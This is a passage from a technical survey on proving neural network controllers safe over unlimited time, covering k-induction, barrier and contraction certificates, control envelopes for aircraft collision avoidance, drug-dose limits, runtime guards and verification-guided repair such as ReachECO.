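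Pensieve is therefore the only one of these case studies with a safety proof by k-induction, and the proof is narrow. The formula fixes the video buffer at four seconds and the last resolution at the second lowest. It gives all eight recent downloads the same duration, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The property to prove is only that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution under these conditions. Since the formula describes a single decision, the proof needs only one copy of the network and does not really use induction.

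For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues used abstraction instead of induction. They let the share of the cluster in use take any value and proved that, with five identical jobs in the queue, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even when the cluster is full. So the violations Eliyahu and colleagues had found were the controller's normal behaviour.

### What the environment models leave out

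At each step, the Aurora model discards the oldest measurements and adds new ones, which can take any values within the stated limits. It does not describe how the sending rate affects losses or delays. Because the model over-approximates the behavior of real connections, a correct proof would hold for any connection, but a violation may be one that no real connection could produce.

The properties also cover only the controller's reactions, not their effects. Even a correct proof that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss would not show that it lowers the rate enough to end the congestion.

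The Pensieve model, by contrast, leaves out behaviours that can really occur. Past download times and speeds depend on each other in a non-linear way that the verifier cannot handle, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed the download times. The proof therefore does not apply to a connection whose download times vary.

The verified networks differ from the original systems too. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's smooth units with ReLUs and retrained it, and the rewards were similar. Pensieve and DeepRM originally output probabilities for their actions, but the verified versions always take the action with the highest value.

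### Finding bounds by binary search

Even when a property fails, one can bound how badly it fails. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate on a perfect connection, so Amir and colleagues looked for a limit on the size of that mistake. They first asked whether the output can be at or below some negative number b. If it can't, the limit is above b; if it can, the limit is at b or lower. Each query halves the range, so 14 queries narrow an interval of width 100 to less than 0.01. On Aurora, the search finished within seconds.

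Amir and colleagues ran a second search for the amounts of packet loss at which Aurora always lowers its rate. They ran it on several copies of Aurora that they had trained on the same data to similar rewards, and found a difference that an average reward would not have revealed. Some copies failed only when the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets received was at least twice the lowest. For others, the absolute size of the ratios mattered.

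Amir and colleagues call these bounds invariants, but the two searches examine only single decisions and never check that a step stays inside a set. If that check were added, a binary search on the toy loop with starts in [0, 0.05] would find [−0.2, 0.2], the same invariant found earlier by rounding. In other loops, wind can push the state out of a set that is too small, and the controller may lose control near the edge of one that is too large. A binary search can then miss the sizes in between that work.

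### Later tools

Yang and colleagues built Reinfier, which runs bounded checks and k-induction with a choice of network verifiers. Users write properties in a concise language modelled on Python, which is meant to prevent encoding mistakes like the one in whiRL. Reinfier also generalises the binary search by varying a number in the property to find breakpoints, the values at which the verifier's result changes. For Aurora under heavy loss with short delays, it found that an eventual reduction is guaranteed only when the sender transmits about 50 times as many packets as arrive.

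Eliyahu and colleagues had already run their checks during training. The Aurora properties that passed did so after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never passed. Yang and colleagues' system, Reintrainer, feeds the results back into training by measuring how far the controller is from satisfying a property and adjusting the reward accordingly. On six standard control tasks, all the final controllers satisfied the properties chosen for them. Three of those properties concern single decisions, such as not accelerating left while the mountain car is moving fast to the right. Yang and colleagues add that for properties over several steps, Reinfier cannot by itself handle randomness or an unknown environment.

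More recent work applies k-induction to a numerical function of the state. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, look for a function V and numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that

- V is at most γ in the first k states of every run
- V is at least η in every unsafe state
- if V is at most δ in k consecutive states, it is at most δ in the next one.

This method is k-induction with "V is at most δ" in place of "the state is good". It trains a neural network to serve as V and has certified systems with up to 13,659 state variables. The system must be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Raising the variables of an unsafe state must also never make it safe. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses similar functions to bound the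 probability of staying safe forever under random disturbances.

If a system is safe under all disturbances, such a function exists for every k, including k = 1. A larger k therefore never proves safety where no one-step certificate exists, but it may allow a simpler function, as k = 3 made "not bad" sufficient in the five-state example.

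## Certificates that need only a one-step check

The closure test builds an invariant by following the reachable states until nothing new appears. If someone proposes a set I at the outset, three checks replace the infinite run:

- Start: every starting state is in I.
- Safety: no state in I is unsafe.
- Step: if x is in I and x → x′, then x′ is in I.

Such a set is an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe states, so no run is ever unsafe. Errors can't build up, because no check covers more than one step. An engineer can guess the set I or a neural network can learn it, since a bad proposal will fail one of the checks.

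The set of all safe states often fails the step check, as it did for cruise control. A good proposal leaves out the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes I by the sign of a function B, with B(x) ≤ 0 inside I. The three checks become:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0 and x → x′, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

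For the toy loop, B(x) = x² − 1 works as a certificate. Runs start in [−1, 1], where B is at most 0. Unsafe states have |x| above 1.5, where B is above 1.25. The step condition holds because B(x) ≤ 0 means |x| ≤ 1, so the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 in absolute value, and B is at most 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 there. B therefore stays at or below 0 at every step, so the loop never reaches an unsafe state.

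A computer can find such a proof by writing the claim as a sum of terms that obviously cannot be negative. For the step condition, one such identity is

1 − (0.5x + w)² = 0.5(1 − x²) + 2(0.01 − w²) + (0.5x − w)² + 0.48.

When x² ≤ 1 and w² ≤ 0.01, every term on the right is at least 0, so the square of the next state is at most 1. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out. This argument is called a sum-of-squares proof.

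*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses a stronger step condition, B(x′) ≤ B(x) for every step from every state. Any weighted average of two functions that meet this condition also meets it, which makes the search a convex optimisation problem. But the condition can rule out good certificates. In the toy loop, x² − 1 fails it because a gust can push the car from 0 to 0.1, which raises the function's value from −1 to −0.99.

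No other polynomial works for the toy loop either. Whenever |x| is below 0.2, one gust leaves the car where it is, and slightly different gusts move it a little to either side. B must not rise in any of these cases, so its slope is zero everywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. A polynomial with zero slope on an interval is constant, and a constant cannot separate safe states from unsafe ones. A function with a flat bottom, such as max(x², 0.04) − 1, does meet the stronger condition.

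Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down, can also supply invariants. Suppose a function V satisfies V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν at every step, for some κ between 0 and 1. Then, for any ρ ≥ ν/κ, no step leaves the set where V ≤ ρ. Li and colleagues give a version of this rule that a neural network verifier can check. In the toy loop, V(x) = |x| with κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1 gives ρ ≥ 0.2, so the smallest such set is the interval [−0.2, 0.2] found earlier by rounding.

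### The continuous-time form

Barrier certificates had previously been used to test whether a model fits measured data. Prajna and Jadbabaie brought them to safety verification in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). The systems in that paper move continuously, so the step condition becomes a condition on the rate at which B changes along the motion. If the state obeys dx/dt = f(x, d), where d is the disturbance, that rate is ∇B(x)·f(x, d).

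Suppose the toy car steers continuously, with dx/dt = −0.5x + w. Then B(x) = x² − 1 changes at the rate 2x(−0.5x + w) = −x² + 2xw. At the boundary, where x is 1 or −1, that rate is at most −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. Since B is falling wherever it equals 0, it can never become positive.

The main theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie requires only that the rate be at most 0 wherever B = 0, which is too weak to guarantee safety. For example, take dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³. The rate is 3x², which is 0 at the only point where B = 0, so the condition holds. Yet a run that starts at −1 passes through 0 and reaches any unsafe state beyond it. The theorem holds if the rate is required to be strictly negative where B = 0, as in later papers, or at most 0 everywhere, as in the convex version that the 2004 paper also gives.

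The method extends to hybrid systems, which switch between modes such as accelerating and braking. Each mode gets its own function, and a further condition ensures that a switch never takes the state from a non-positive value to a positive one. When everything is polynomial, a solver can use sums of squares to search for the coefficients of B, and the computation required grows polynomially with the number of state variables if the degrees stay fixed. However, networks with ReLU, sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent units aren't polynomials.

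### Training a network to be the certificate

B can itself be a neural network. The usual training method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Sample states and train B to reduce a loss, a number that adds up the violations of the three conditions at those states.
2. Search for other states at which a condition fails.
3. Add any such states to the sample and return to step 1.
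4. When the search finds nothing more, run a sound verifier over the whole region. It may prove the conditions, find another violation or run out of time.

The last step is essential because even a loss of exactly zero proves nothing. Suppose we add three hidden units to the toy controller:

u = −0.5x + 2000·[ReLU(x − 0.704) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.705) + ReLU(x − 0.706)].

The new part is zero except in a spike between 0.704 and 0.706. If we sample every hundredth from −1 to 1, then B(x) = x² − 1 passes at all 201 points and the loss is zero. But at x = 0.705 the spike adds 2 to the action, and the car jumps to about 2.35. A verifier that bounds the action over the whole interval from 0.70 to 0.71 will always detect this jump.

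Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, build verification into the training loss. Their program feeds whole sets through the network and computes the largest value B could take on the starting set, the smallest on the unsafe set and the largest rate of change where B could be 0. The loss penalises these worst cases, so a loss of zero is a proof without a separate verification step, but even a small positive loss proves nothing. The hardest part is finding where B = 0, since that boundary moves with every training update. To find it, the program repeatedly splits the state space and discards every piece on which B cannot be 0.

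Li and colleagues describe a similar method, certified training, which uses bounds from α,β-CROWN. It divides the region into boxes, penalises each box where the bound falls short and splits the boxes that remain difficult. On a two-dimensional quadrotor model, it produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained by CEGIS. Li and colleagues say CEGIS typically needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify.

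### What the verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN checks conditions over boxes, but the invariant {B ≤ 0} is rarely a box. Demanding that the step condition hold throughout a surrounding box would often fail, because the controller may misbehave in states outside the invariant. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition as "B(x) > 0 or B(x′) ≤ 0" for every x in the box. The verifier first uses gradients to look for a violation, and then applies branch and bound until one of the two alternatives holds on each piece. In continuous time it also has to bound the gradient of B, which it does by adding the gradient calculation to the computation graph.

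Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, also bound the gradient with linear functions. Older tools gave the exact non-linear conditions to a general-purpose solver, which limited them to small networks. The linear bounds let Vertovec and colleagues verify larger certificate networks, including ones with smooth units. However, a control barrier function shows only that in each state some action keeps the system inside the set. Proving a trained controller safe requires checking the condition for the action the controller actually chooses.

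Alavi and colleagues certified the largest systems, all of them monotone, including a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and the example with 13,659. The toy loop is monotone too, since raising x or w raises 0.5x + w. In the cell [0.5, 1], the highest next state comes from x = 1 and the strongest gust to the right, so one simulator query gives an upper limit of 0.6 for the whole cell. The same method works in higher dimensions, and if the cells are suitably chosen, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. A controller that overcorrects can make a system non-monotone, as u = −2x does in the toy loop. The benchmarks are models such as traffic flow and coupled oscillators, so the result with 13,659 variables is weak evidence of what is feasible for an ordinary neural controller.

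### Contraction certificates

A contraction certificate proves that any two runs of the loop get closer together. In the toy loop, the distance between two runs with the same wind halves at every step. For more complicated systems, a learned function called a metric defines the distance and may weight some directions more than others.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a metric for a quadrotor with 10 state variables. Training took less than 10 minutes, excluding compilation, and produced a verified ten-dimensional region in which the loop contracts. The condition for contraction involves a 10-by-10 matrix whose 100 entries each have a range of possible values. Checking every combination of endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but a theorem about such matrices reduces this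 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The algebraic form of the condition also affects whether the program can prove it. In a one-variable example, the program has to show that a quantity is never positive. Bounding the expression in standard form gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove this. Bounding the factored form gives a range of −5 to 0, which is enough.

A contraction certificate does not prove safety by itself, because runs can leave the region where it holds. If a steady wind adds 2 to the next state in the toy loop, the distance between any two runs still halves at every step, but all runs head towards 4, and every run that starts in [−1, 1] soon becomes unsafe. Contraction is useful for following a planned route, because runs that begin close to a safe reference run stay close to it, as long as one can also show that they remain in the verified region.

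### Control envelopes

For many machines, engineers already know which actions are safe. A control envelope is a rule that lists the safe actions in each state. It usually allows several, so a network can choose among them for comfort or fuel economy.

We can write such a rule for the cruise control problem with continuous motion between decisions. Let p be the gap in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second. As before, the car decides every tenth of a second whether to brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Braking until the speeds match uses v²/2 metres of the gap, so we take p > v²/2 as the invariant for a car that is closing in. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the gap must exceed 32 metres.

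If the car brakes for a tenth of a second, it closes 0.795 metres and its closing speed falls to 7.9, which requires a gap of 31.205 metres. The two numbers add up to exactly 32, so braking preserves the invariant. If it accelerates instead, it closes 0.805 metres and its closing speed rises to 8.1, which requires 32.805 metres. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap exceeds 33.61 metres. In general, the envelope always allows braking, and it allows accelerating if

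p > (v + 0.1)²/2 + 0.1v + 0.005.

Any controller that obeys this rule in every state of the invariant is safe forever. To prove a particular network safe, we only need to show that it never accelerates in a state with p > v²/2 where the formula forbids it. This check uses one copy of the network and needs no time horizon.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It has four steps:

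1. A person writes the envelope and the equations of motion in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The person then proves the envelope safe for any number of decisions with the proof assistant KeYmaera X, or takes an existing proof from the literature.
2. A tool called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that is true when an action is allowed in a given state.
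3. A network verifier searches for a state in the invariant for which the network's action makes the formula false.
4. If there is no such state, every step of the network's loop is also a step of the envelope's loop, and the unbounded proof carries over.

The last step reuses the simulation argument, pairing each state in the invariant with itself. Teuber and colleagues make this rigorous by describing the network as a program in the same logic and proving that a successful check implies a safety proof for that program. The envelope's proof already covers the continuous motion, so the network verifier does not need to handle it.

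The one-step check can be difficult because most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard form. The cruise control rule contains v², and realistic envelopes combine many such conditions with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to handle these conditions. It divides the inputs into regions, replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and sends one query per region to an ordinary network verifier. Their aircraft case study required about 19,000 queries, whereas simply rewriting the formula into the standard form could have produced up to 39 trillion.

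The linear approximations can cause false alarms, so Mosaic checks violations found by the verifier with an exact solver. Each violation has an on/off pattern of ReLU units, and the network is linear wherever that pattern holds. The solver tests the original curved condition on that region, using no more variables than the network has inputs. For piecewise-linear networks and polynomial conditions, Mosaic therefore finds a violation if and only if one exists, given enough time.

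### Aircraft collision avoidance

The main case study is a set of networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They are neural versions of part of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and chooses among nine advisories. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for this problem.

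The analysis covered an intruder in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the potential collision. The result depends on the advisory the pilot is already following.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Violating regions | First violation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
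| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

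In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more when the network orders a descent at 1,500 or more. Six seconds later there is a near collision that a different advisory would have avoided. An envelope may forbid some harmless actions, so a violation alone doesn't show that a collision will follow, but a concrete flight path like this one does.

The exact check was also needed to prove the network safe for "do not climb", where the linear approximations produced only false alarms and the exact solver removed them.

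The two safe results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is needed, because the envelope's original proof excludes it too. They also apply only to intruders that stay level. When Teuber and colleagues searched some of the cases in which the intruder climbs or descends, they found violations even for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

These networks, with 270 ReLU units, were the largest they had verified. They report that related work on safety over unlimited time had handled at most 30 units in similar settings. For cruise control, their tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its violations. In a third case study, a network that steered a Zeppelin performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

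### A limit on drug doses

*Vancomycert* applies the same division of labour to medicine. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units chooses a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The paper aims to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the patient receives.

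After a dose D, the model concentration rises to a peak and then falls:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume it spreads through. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose D. The safety rule requires that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak not exceed the limit, so it is linear in the network's output. If the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 12, a dose may add at most 8 at its peak.

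Marabou checks this rule for every patient state in the allowed ranges, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the argument for any number of doses. The time between doses must be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so that the contributions of all earlier doses are falling by the time a new one is given. The new peak therefore cannot push the total over the limit.

The theorem has a gap, however, because its total includes only the doses that the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood at the start affects the first decision, but the formula omits it after that. Suppose the patient starts at 19 with a limit of 20, and the body eliminates 10% of the drug per hour. After 12 hours, more than 5 of the original 19 units remain, but the formula includes only what is left of the small first dose, so it would allow a second dose that takes the true concentration above 20. The theorem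 is sound for patients who start with none of the drug. The same argument would cover all patients if the model included the leftover drug in the total and passed that total to the network, because the leftover amount only falls.

The case study demonstrates a method, not a usable treatment. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and nobody has evaluated how well the network treats an infection. Rocq also accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

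### A simple program that guards the network

Zhu and colleagues prove a simpler controller safe instead of verifying the network itself. Their program searches for a short formula that imitates the network, then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate for that formula. If verification fails, the program uses the counterexample to guide a new search.

One of their examples is a pendulum that has to stay upright. It starts within 20 degrees of vertical and must never tilt by 90 degrees or more, and the angular speed has similar limits. From a neural controller, their program derived the rule

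action = −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular speed

and found an invariant for it. A proof about this rule doesn't transfer to the network, which may act differently. The rule therefore stands guard while the machine is running. At each step, the guard predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state lies in the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the rule chooses the action, which the proof guarantees will keep the state in the invariant.

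In the toy loop, such a guard could use the invariant [−1, 1] and the fallback rule u = −0.5x. Since gusts can shift the state by up to 0.1, the guard accepts the network's action only if |x + u| ≤ 0.9. At x = 0.8, it would accept any action from −1.7 to 0.1. If the network proposed 0.3, the guard would replace it with −0.4.

In simulations of the pendulum, the guard never had to intervene. Zhu and colleagues report a runtime overhead of typically a few percent across their experiments. The guard's check resembles the one in VerSAILLE, but it runs during operation and only for states that occur. The drawback is that the finished machine needs the guard, a reliable model for its predictions, and sensors good enough to detect when the state is about to leave the invariant.

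### Who has to supply what

These methods and the closure test divide the work differently between people and computers.

| Method | A person supplies | The computer supplies | If the controller is retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach set | the model and a suitable shape for the sets | the invariant, step by step | compute the sets again |
| Learned barrier | the model, a region and a training procedure | the function B and its verification | recheck the step condition, and retrain B if it fails |
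| Control envelope | the model, the safe actions and an unbounded proof | one check of the network | repeat that check |
| Guard program | the model and a template for the program | the program and its invariant | nothing, while the guard stays in place |

An envelope requires the most expertise, but the same proof can be used for any number of networks. It suits areas such as aviation and driving, where control engineers have spent decades studying which actions are safe. For a new kind of machine, such knowledge may not exist, and a learned barrier or a reach set is then more realistic.

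The methods also differ in the states they cover. A reach set covers only states that some run can reach, plus any that the over-approximation adds. An envelope check covers every state in the envelope's invariant, so it fails if the network picks a bad action in any of them, even one it would never enter. But if the check succeeds, the guarantee holds from any of those states, including ones that the machine reaches only because a person or another system was in control beforehand.

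Few neural controllers are safe over unlimited time, and Teuber and colleagues write that this shortage is the bottleneck for further case studies.

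## What to do when the proof fails

A proof attempt can fail because the controller is unsafe, because the abstract model is too coarse, or because the program runs out of time or memory. If the controller is unsafe, we have to change it, but if the model is too coarse, we only need to add detail to the model. To tell these two cases apart, we can try to reproduce the abstract counterexample in the detailed model. If the program ran out of time or memory, there is no counterexample to reproduce, so the failure is not evidence that the controller is unsafe or that the model is too coarse.

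### Replaying a counterexample

Suppose the toy loop starts in [1, 1.5], and a kerb on the left makes every state below −0.3 unsafe. In the seven-cell model, cell 3 covers [−0.5, 0], so it now contains unsafe states and counts as unsafe. A search finds the abstract trace 6, 4, 3. To replay it, we compute the real states at each step and keep only those in the right cell:

- step 0: all the starting states, [1, 1.5], lie in cell 6
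- step 1: they lead to [0.4, 0.85], of which [0.4, 0.5] lies in cell 4
- step 2: those states lead to [0.1, 0.35], and none of that lies in cell 3.

No real run follows this trace, so the counterexample is spurious. Real runs can follow the longer trace 6, 4, 4, 3, but those runs never end left of −0.05.

Splitting cell 3 at −0.3 fixes the proof. The right-hand part, [−0.3, 0], leads in one step to [−0.25, 0.1], and cells 4, 5 and 6 have no successors below −0.1. No arrow leads from any of these cells to the unsafe left-hand part, so the loop is safe forever.

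If the kerb is at −0.1 instead, a leftward gust of 0.1 at every step produces the real run 1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05, −0.125. No refinement can remove this run, so the controller has to change.

Clarke and colleagues call this cycle of checking, replaying and splitting "counterexample-guided abstraction refinement", or CEGAR. With polyhedra, the refinement can add a direction instead of splitting a cell. For example, rectangles produced a false crash in cruise control because they lacked a direction for the gap between the cars.

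Refinement may never finish, even for a safe loop. With the kerb at −0.2, real runs get arbitrarily close to it but never cross it. A program that always cuts cells in half makes cuts at −0.25, −0.125, −0.1875 and so on, but never at −0.2. One cell therefore always contains both reachable and unsafe states, and the program keeps refining until its budget runs out. A single cut at −0.2 would have completed the proof, so a program that exhausts its budget may need a different cut rather than a faster computer.

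For a neural controller, the replay itself usually has to over-approximate. If the computed set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious. If it doesn't, the program still has to find an actual unsafe run to prove the controller unsafe.

### Controllers that take one action per cell

Verification becomes much easier if the controller takes the same action everywhere in a cell. In the toy loop, we could give each cell the action that the original controller takes at the cell's midpoint, which is −0.125 for cell 4. The next state from cell 4 is then x − 0.125 + w, and we can calculate that it lies in [−0.225, 0.475] without analysing a network.

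The cell controller's drawback is coarser steering. If the car starts just left of 0.5 and the wind pushes it right at full strength, the original controller takes 4 steps to bring it within 0.225 of the middle, while the cell controller takes 11.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) trains networks from the beginning to act on cells, each made up of one interval per state variable, instead of exact states. The network receives only the two ends of each interval, so it cannot distinguish between states in the same cell. After training, the program builds a finite graph whose arrows show the possible moves between cells, and checks the required properties on that graph. If a property fails in some cells, the program splits those cells into smaller ones and trains the network again.

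Trainify doesn't replay its counterexamples, because the starting state that led to a bad cell can't be determined from the cell. Some of the cuts are therefore unnecessary, and each round of cuts requires more training. To limit the number of cells, the program cuts only along variables in the property, which may be the wrong ones. If the property is that a car reaches some position, Trainify cuts position more finely, even when the lost detail concerns speed.

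Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property on six control tasks, and Trainify verified all of them. For conventionally trained networks of the same size, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved eight of the 16, did not support six, and could not decide two. Simulation found real violations in three of the eight unproved cases.

Of ten networks trained with Trainify, four earned more reward than their conventional counterparts, four earned the same and two earned slightly less (−29 against −26, and −27 against −24). The size of the network hardly affected Trainify's verification time. On the mountain car, increasing each layer from 16 to 200 units raised that time from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds. Several of the proofs cover unlimited time, including one that a pendulum always stays within 90 degrees of upright.

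However, some arrows may be missing. Jin and colleagues compute the range of next states with SciPy, a numerical library whose optimisers can miss the true maximum, and a range that is too small can leave out an arrow. A worked example in their paper has a range that is too small. For a mountain car with position between 0 and 0.2 and velocity between 0 and 0.02, it gives 0.0165 as the highest next velocity, but the equation printed beside it allows 0.0189.

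*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gets the same effect by adding a layer to the network that rounds each input to the borders of its cell. Its verifier, BBReach, tracks sets of states rather than building a graph. It cuts each set along the cell borders, runs the network once on each piece to get an action, and joins neighbouring results to keep their number manageable.

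BBReach proved all 28 of its test cases, with rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks. On ordinary networks of the same sizes, the verifier Polar proved 24 and Verisig 2.0 proved 11, although Verisig does not support the ReLU networks that made up half of the cases. For a network with four layers of 200 units, BBReach took 8 seconds on one processor core, Polar took 157 and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443. Finer cells make BBReach slower, and its proofs cover only the time until the system reaches a goal.

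### Training on whole sets

One can also keep an ordinary network and train it to be easy to verify. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, compute reach sets during training and penalise any overlap with the unsafe set. They begin with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthen it. They also keep a record of starting regions that came close to failing at earlier steps, so that later training does not undo the progress there. If some regions still fail at the end, they train separate controllers for them.

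The next table compares this method with five others. A proof counts only if it covers every starting state. The best proof and the best reward among the other five may come from different methods.

| Task | Steps proved | Best other proof | Reward | Best other reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
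| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Most of the longer proofs reduced reward only slightly, but the one for lane following reduced it by 44%. In that task, the other controllers already stayed safe when started from at least 99.9% of the sampled states. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a proof over a fixed horizon is weaker than an invariant.

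Wendl, Koller and colleagues apply the idea to observation errors in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They pass the whole set of possible observations through the network and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. If the action hardly changes within the error range, the errors add little to the next reach set. Their controllers passed verification with input errors up to nine times as large as controllers from standard training could handle.

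### Repairing only the cells that cause the failure

Retraining changes the whole network, so it can cause new failures while removing old ones. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a program that instead changes the action only in selected groups of states, called cells. It works on controllers that compare each input with a list of thresholds and feed the results into a circuit of small lookup tables, which gradient descent can train. The thresholds divide the states into cells, and the controller takes the same action throughout each cell. The cruise controllers have 81 thresholds for each of two inputs, which gives 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells.

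The action that causes a crash may come several steps before it. In this version of cruise control, the controller chooses an action every tenth of a second, and the car can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Suppose the controller always coasts and the car is 3.9 metres behind the lead car, closing at 20 metres per second.

1. Forward analysis finds that the gap shrinks to 1.9 metres and that the car then crashes.
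2. ReachECO looks for a better action at 1.9 metres. Full braking leaves a gap of 0.4 metres and a closing speed of 10, so it avoids a crash in that step.
3. Forward analysis resumes and fails at 0.4 metres, where even full braking ends in a crash. ReachECO marks this state as lost and goes back to 1.9 metres. Every action there leads to a crash sooner or later, so it goes back again.
4. At 3.9 metres, full braking leaves a gap of 2.4 metres and a closing speed of 10. One more step of braking brings the closing speed to zero with 1.9 metres to spare. The repair is to brake at 3.9 metres.

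ReachECO does this with boxes of states rather than single states. Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so each search keeps every workable action it finds. A constraint solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all the searches, staying close to the original controller where it can. If no choice works, ReachECO goes back to an earlier step. After a repair, it repeats the forward analysis from the first step the repair could affect, because new actions can lead to new states.

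To save time, the forward analysis merges boxes that lie in the same cell, which can cause false alarms. When a merged box fails, ReachECO replays the step without merging and drops the alarm if the failure disappears. But the replay uses the same over-approximation of the car's motion, so an alarm that remains may still be false.

The finished repair is a small circuit beside the original one. It detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output there. In every other cell it adds zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before.

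### Results on three tasks

The next table summarises the repairs. The cruise control results are for the case where ReachECO was given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

| Task | Controllers | Unsafe sampled runs before repair | Cells changed | Certificate covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 5 | 12% to 33% | 91 on average | unlimited time |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 0%, 0% and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 | the time until docking |
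| Car2D, steering past obstacles | 1 | none in 1,000 | 39 | the time until the goal |

All five cruise controllers reached closure within 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving. After the repair, none crashed in 1,000 test runs each, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Before the repair, they crashed in a quarter of their runs, with a penalty of 2,000 points per crash. Avoiding those penalties accounts for about a third of the rise, and most of the rest is probably reward that the cars would have earned had they not crashed. The rise therefore does not mean that safety repairs generally improve performance.

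When Kresse and colleagues gave ReachECO only the set of crash states, with full braking as the sole alternative action, it still repaired all five controllers, but took 19 seconds instead of 2 and changed 153 cells instead of 91. The repairs made with full information changed the controller's output in 8% of states, whereas retraining the same kind of controller until it passed changed it in 97%.

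The docking problem required more than 850 steps of analysis. ReachECO certified a larger starting region than the one in the ARCH competition, where no tool has solved it. However, the competition fixes the network in advance, while Kresse and colleagues trained controllers designed for verification.

The Car2D controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The verifier found a possible violation at step 3, and ReachECO took 42 seconds to produce a controller it could certify. It changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells, or about 0.1%, and sampled runs almost never visit some of them. Kresse and colleagues could not determine whether those cells contained rare failures or false alarms.

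### What the ReachECO theorems assume

The soundness theorem guarantees that any controller the program returns is safe for the certified period. It assumes that the computed sets contain every state the system can reach, including those between decisions, and that the program recomputes every step a repair might affect.

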